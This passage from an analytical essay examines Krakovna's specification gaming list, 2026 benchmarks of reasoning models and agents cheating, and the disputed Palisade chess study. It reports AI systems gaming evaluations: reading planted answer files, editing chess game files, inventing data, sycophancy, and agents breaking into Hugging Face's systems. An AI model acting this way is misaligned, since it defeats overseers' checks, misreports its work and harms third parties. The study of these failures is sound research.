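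The skin cancer model that relied on rulers is no longer on the master list, but cases like it fit naturally in the second spreadsheet. Hadshar discusses the model under goal misgeneralisation, and notes that a system with the wrong goal may also perform its task badly. A model that looks for rulers will fail to detect cancer in photographs without them.

Language model failures are again difficult to sort. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This may not be goal misgeneralisation, because the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first and so might have rewarded the advice. A companion post to the paper, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, reports that the InstructGPT researchers guessed that some raters would have scored such answers highly and others poorly.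 Under the test the post proposes, the failure is goal misgeneralisation if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming otherwise. For most deployed chatbots, people outside the company can't find out what the raters would have preferred.

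## What the list is used for and what it can show

Krakovna has used the master list in her research and to persuade people that safety problems are hard and need general solutions. In her review of the list around the end of 2019, she wrote that people often respond to a single case of specification gaming by suggesting a way to close the loophole. She found it easier to show that this approach "does not scale" when she could present 50 cases. Fifty loopholes are much less obvious in hindsight than any one of them can seem.

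Krakovna argues that designers can't rely on closing loopholes one at a time because there are many different ones, even though a single loophole looks easy to close.

The entries support the premises well. Anyone who reads about the boat race can suggest rewarding the boat for finishing. The loopholes vary widely, from flaws in physics simulators to a person judging a robot hand from one camera angle, and no single patch would close them all.

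The entries don't provide enough evidence for the conclusion. The loopholes come from dozens of separate projects, and each designer only has to close the ones in their own system. To support the conclusion, the entries would have to show that new loopholes keep appearing after each repair, but most end with the exploit. Ofria's digital organisms, which played dead to pass his test, are one of the few cases with a longer history. His first repair left a new loophole, but his second solved the problem.

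To test Krakovna's conclusion, someone would have to follow projects over time and record what happened after each repair. Those records would still miss the loopholes nobody noticed, and her conclusion is most convincing for those because designers can't patch them until they find them.

Other people use the list simply as a source of examples. One LessWrong reviewer used to invent examples when explaining AI risk in conversation. The reviewer was confident they were representative but couldn't say they had really happened, which weakened the point. The list let the reviewer name a real case and find the original source if the other person wanted it. Another reviewer, commenting on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, valued the examples as a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. LessWrong authors were still linking to the post in 2026, in one case from a report on a Milgram-like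 obedience experiment with language models.

One good case is enough for this purpose, so the list's weaker entries do little harm if the speaker avoids them. The boat race, which OpenAI described first-hand, is a safer example than the *Elite Dangerous* superweapons, which may have resulted from a networking bug.

### Why the list gives no rate

The list can't show whether AI systems usually game their objectives, though a reader may conclude that they do after reading 70 cases. Krakovna includes only examples of gaming, and nobody counts the runs without it.

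The list cannot show how common specification gaming is, because nobody knows how many systems researchers have trained or what share of gaming cases reaches the list. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all cases reach the list, so that its 70 entries represent 140 cases. If researchers had trained 1,000 systems in total, 14 percent of them would have gamed their objectives. If they had trained 100,000, the rate would be 0.14 percent. If only one in a hundred cases reached the list, the 70 entries would represent 7,000 cases, and the rate among 100,000 systems would be 7 percent.

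Comparisons within the list have the same weakness. Evolutionary algorithms have slightly more entries than RL, but Lehman and colleagues had asked researchers in that field for anecdotes, which would produce a higher count even if evolutionary algorithms gamed their objectives less often. The growth from 30 entries to about 70 doesn't show that gaming became more common, since some of the additions describe work from the 1990s. The list also can't show whether a remedy works, because that requires knowing how often gaming occurred before and after the remedy was applied.

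The list shows that specification gaming happens and takes many forms. This would hold even if a reader discarded every doubtful entry, because dozens would remain.

### Toy environments

In 2023, Hadshar asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for real-world examples of AI failures. She praised the existing collections but complained that almost all their cases came from "demos/toy environments" rather than deployed systems. She thought real-world cases would convince more people.

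The complaint is fair, because only four of the 69 entries in the later saved copy of the list, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, clearly concern systems released to the public: two about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, one about Meta's Galactica and the superweapons story. None of the four is a convincing case of specification gaming, because it is unclear what the Bing chatbot or Galactica was scored on, or whether the superweapons involved any learning. Galactica was also public for only three days before Meta took it offline.

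An older entry comes closer to what Hadshar wanted because it involved a real competition, although that competition was still a game. Lenat entered Eurisko's designs in a fleet-building contest, where the program exploited the rules by, for example, spending its budget on a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships.

The good entries come from laboratories because readers need to know what a system was scored on to recognise gaming, and researchers publish this for their experiments far more often than companies do for their products. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* predicts that training rewards will become harder to collect and analyse as systems grow more complicated, so the problem may get worse. Toy cases are therefore good for explaining how gaming works, but they provide little evidence of how much damage it does, which was closer to Hadshar's concern. One person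 who replied to her predicted that simple demonstrations would persuade people almost as well, and suggested collecting 20 videos like the one of the boat.

Stronger real-world evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another company that was not part of the test. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

### What measurement adds

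To measure how often gaming occurs, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as gaming and record every run. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this for eight settings, five of which involve no coding, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation and the model's developers or users didn't intend it, which is close to Krakovna's definition.

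In one setting, a model answers customers' questions for a software company and is supposed to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. A model that leaves out the link for one angry customer may have forgotten it, so the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, a comparison that a list of anecdotes doesn't include.

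All the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. To find out whether RL was responsible, they compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, wholly or partly with RL. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent (100 percent would mean twice as often). Averaged across the pairs, the increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

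Differences in ability may explain part of this. The models without the extra training had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, and a model that makes no progress has no chance to game anything.

The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was to let the model skip an impossible task. In a data-entry setting, one of the task files was empty, and some models invented an answer for it. Permission to skip the task brought gaming below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. This worked less well in coding settings where one of the tests was wrong. The second remedy was to tell the model not to use the particular exploit, which nearly eliminated gaming in a sales setting but made less difference in coding.

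This bears directly on Krakovna's argument, because forbidding a specific exploit is the language-model version of closing a loophole. Doing so didn't always work, even when the researchers knew exactly which exploit to forbid. They point out that developers of real products wouldn't know all the possible exploits and so couldn't write such precise warnings.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks. Each environment sets up an expectation of honest work, plants a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines the act that counts as cheating. For example, an agent in a geography contest has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the photograph's metadata points to a file containing reference coordinates. Noticing the pointer doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

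An agent's overall score is the average of its scores in ten categories. Nine measure the percentage of episodes or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth measures sycophancy by how far the agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views. Among nine agents, the overall scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The average can hide large differences between categories. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories, but in mathematics it opened a planted proof, or tried to, in 62 percent of episodes, which accounts for more than half of its overall score.

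CheatBench's definition is broader than Krakovna's. It counts an agent as cheating if it reads a colleague's protein designs, even if it never uses them, whereas an entry on the master list has to describe a system that did well on its measure. The mathematics tasks have no grader for correctness, so there isn't a score to game. Some other tasks can't be passed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw task, for instance, rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. The scores therefore measure how often agents took planted shortcuts, in many cases after honest attempts had failed, and may be much higher than the rate of cheating in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues also warn that an agent with a low score may cheat when it meets other opportunities.

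The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced the average from 47.4 to 2.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 74.9 to 58.9 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, language models can respond to a general instruction that names no loophole. This is a step towards the general solutions Krakovna had in mind, but an unreliable one. The surrounding software matters too. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its maker's own software and in 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative.

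Neither study draws on or cites the master list, so the list's influence on them is indirect at most. Both cite the 2020 post that Krakovna co-wrote for DeepMind. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it for the term "specification gaming" and for the claim that RL agents commonly exploit flawed evaluations during training. A post based on selected cases cannot establish that this is common. Phan and colleagues cite the post as one of the demonstrations that made badly chosen objectives a concrete safety concern. They also cite three other papers that Krakovna co-wrote, two of them on tampering with rewards.

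### The chess study

In February 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research published a study whose results are a borderline case under Krakovna's rule of including only clear hacks. As TIME reported, the researchers asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them, and ran hundreds of trials with each. Some models interfered with the game's files instead of relying on legal moves. Without hints from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this in 37 percent of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of trials.

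Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the study, told TIME that the figures were approximate because companies change their models without notice. The researchers had seen higher rates for o1-preview in preliminary tests, but left them out of the final results after the rates dropped.

Critics objected more to the word "cheating" than to the numbers. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who thought it "anthropomorphizing wildly" to use the word for a model that solves its task with the moves available to it. López adds that the result would show an alignment problem if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and the models had still broken them.

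A critic on LessWrong developed the objection, arguing that the models had access to the files, the instructions encouraged them to look around, and nothing suggested a tournament or a test of chess skill. Editing a game file is cheating in a tournament but normal for a programmer who wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position. The critic compared the researchers to someone who gestures at a pile of branches, asks landscapers to clear up the mess, and loses an unlabelled sculpture made of branches. The loss shows that the instructions were bad, but it shows almost nothing about the landscapers.

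One of the study's authors conceded some ambiguity but thought the behaviour was still fairly clearly cheating. Chess has well-defined rules, the models know them, and most models didn't touch the files although they had the same instructions. The team had also tried other prompts, including one without the suggestion to look around. The critic answered that chess always has rules, so a model can't infer from them whether it is supposed to play chess or solve a puzzle that involves chess. Another participant objected that nobody had ever held specification gaming to this standard. The boat race counts as gaming because the reward was wrong, whether or not the boat misbehaved.

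This last point is right about the definition, but it doesn't settle whether the chess case belongs on a list of clear hacks. Krakovna's rule depends on what the designer wanted. OpenAI wanted its boat to finish the race, but Palisade's researchers wanted to see what the models would do with a task that looked impossible, so only a hypothetical user wanted a fair game of chess. An entry in the list's current format would have to state what that user intended, which is disputed. In any case, only the successful 6 percent would qualify, since a failed attempt doesn't satisfy the objective.

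A different chess test suggests that wording matters a great deal. Phan and colleagues repeated an experiment by Goodhart Labs in which agents could consult a chess engine during a game. The original prompt described the aim as measuring the agents' ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they changed that sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 18 of 20 games to 3, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 6 to none. The models and the shortcut differed from Palisade's, but the result supports the critics' view that an impossible task leaves a model unsure what its user wants, though it doesn't explain the three games in which Astra still used the engine.

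Palisade Research reports a larger effect in a later run with OpenAI's o3 in its fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control*. It also acknowledges that current research on model behaviour "mostly produces existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal less about when and why it does. The chess study gives rates, which no entry on the master list does, but they cover only one task and their meaning is disputed.
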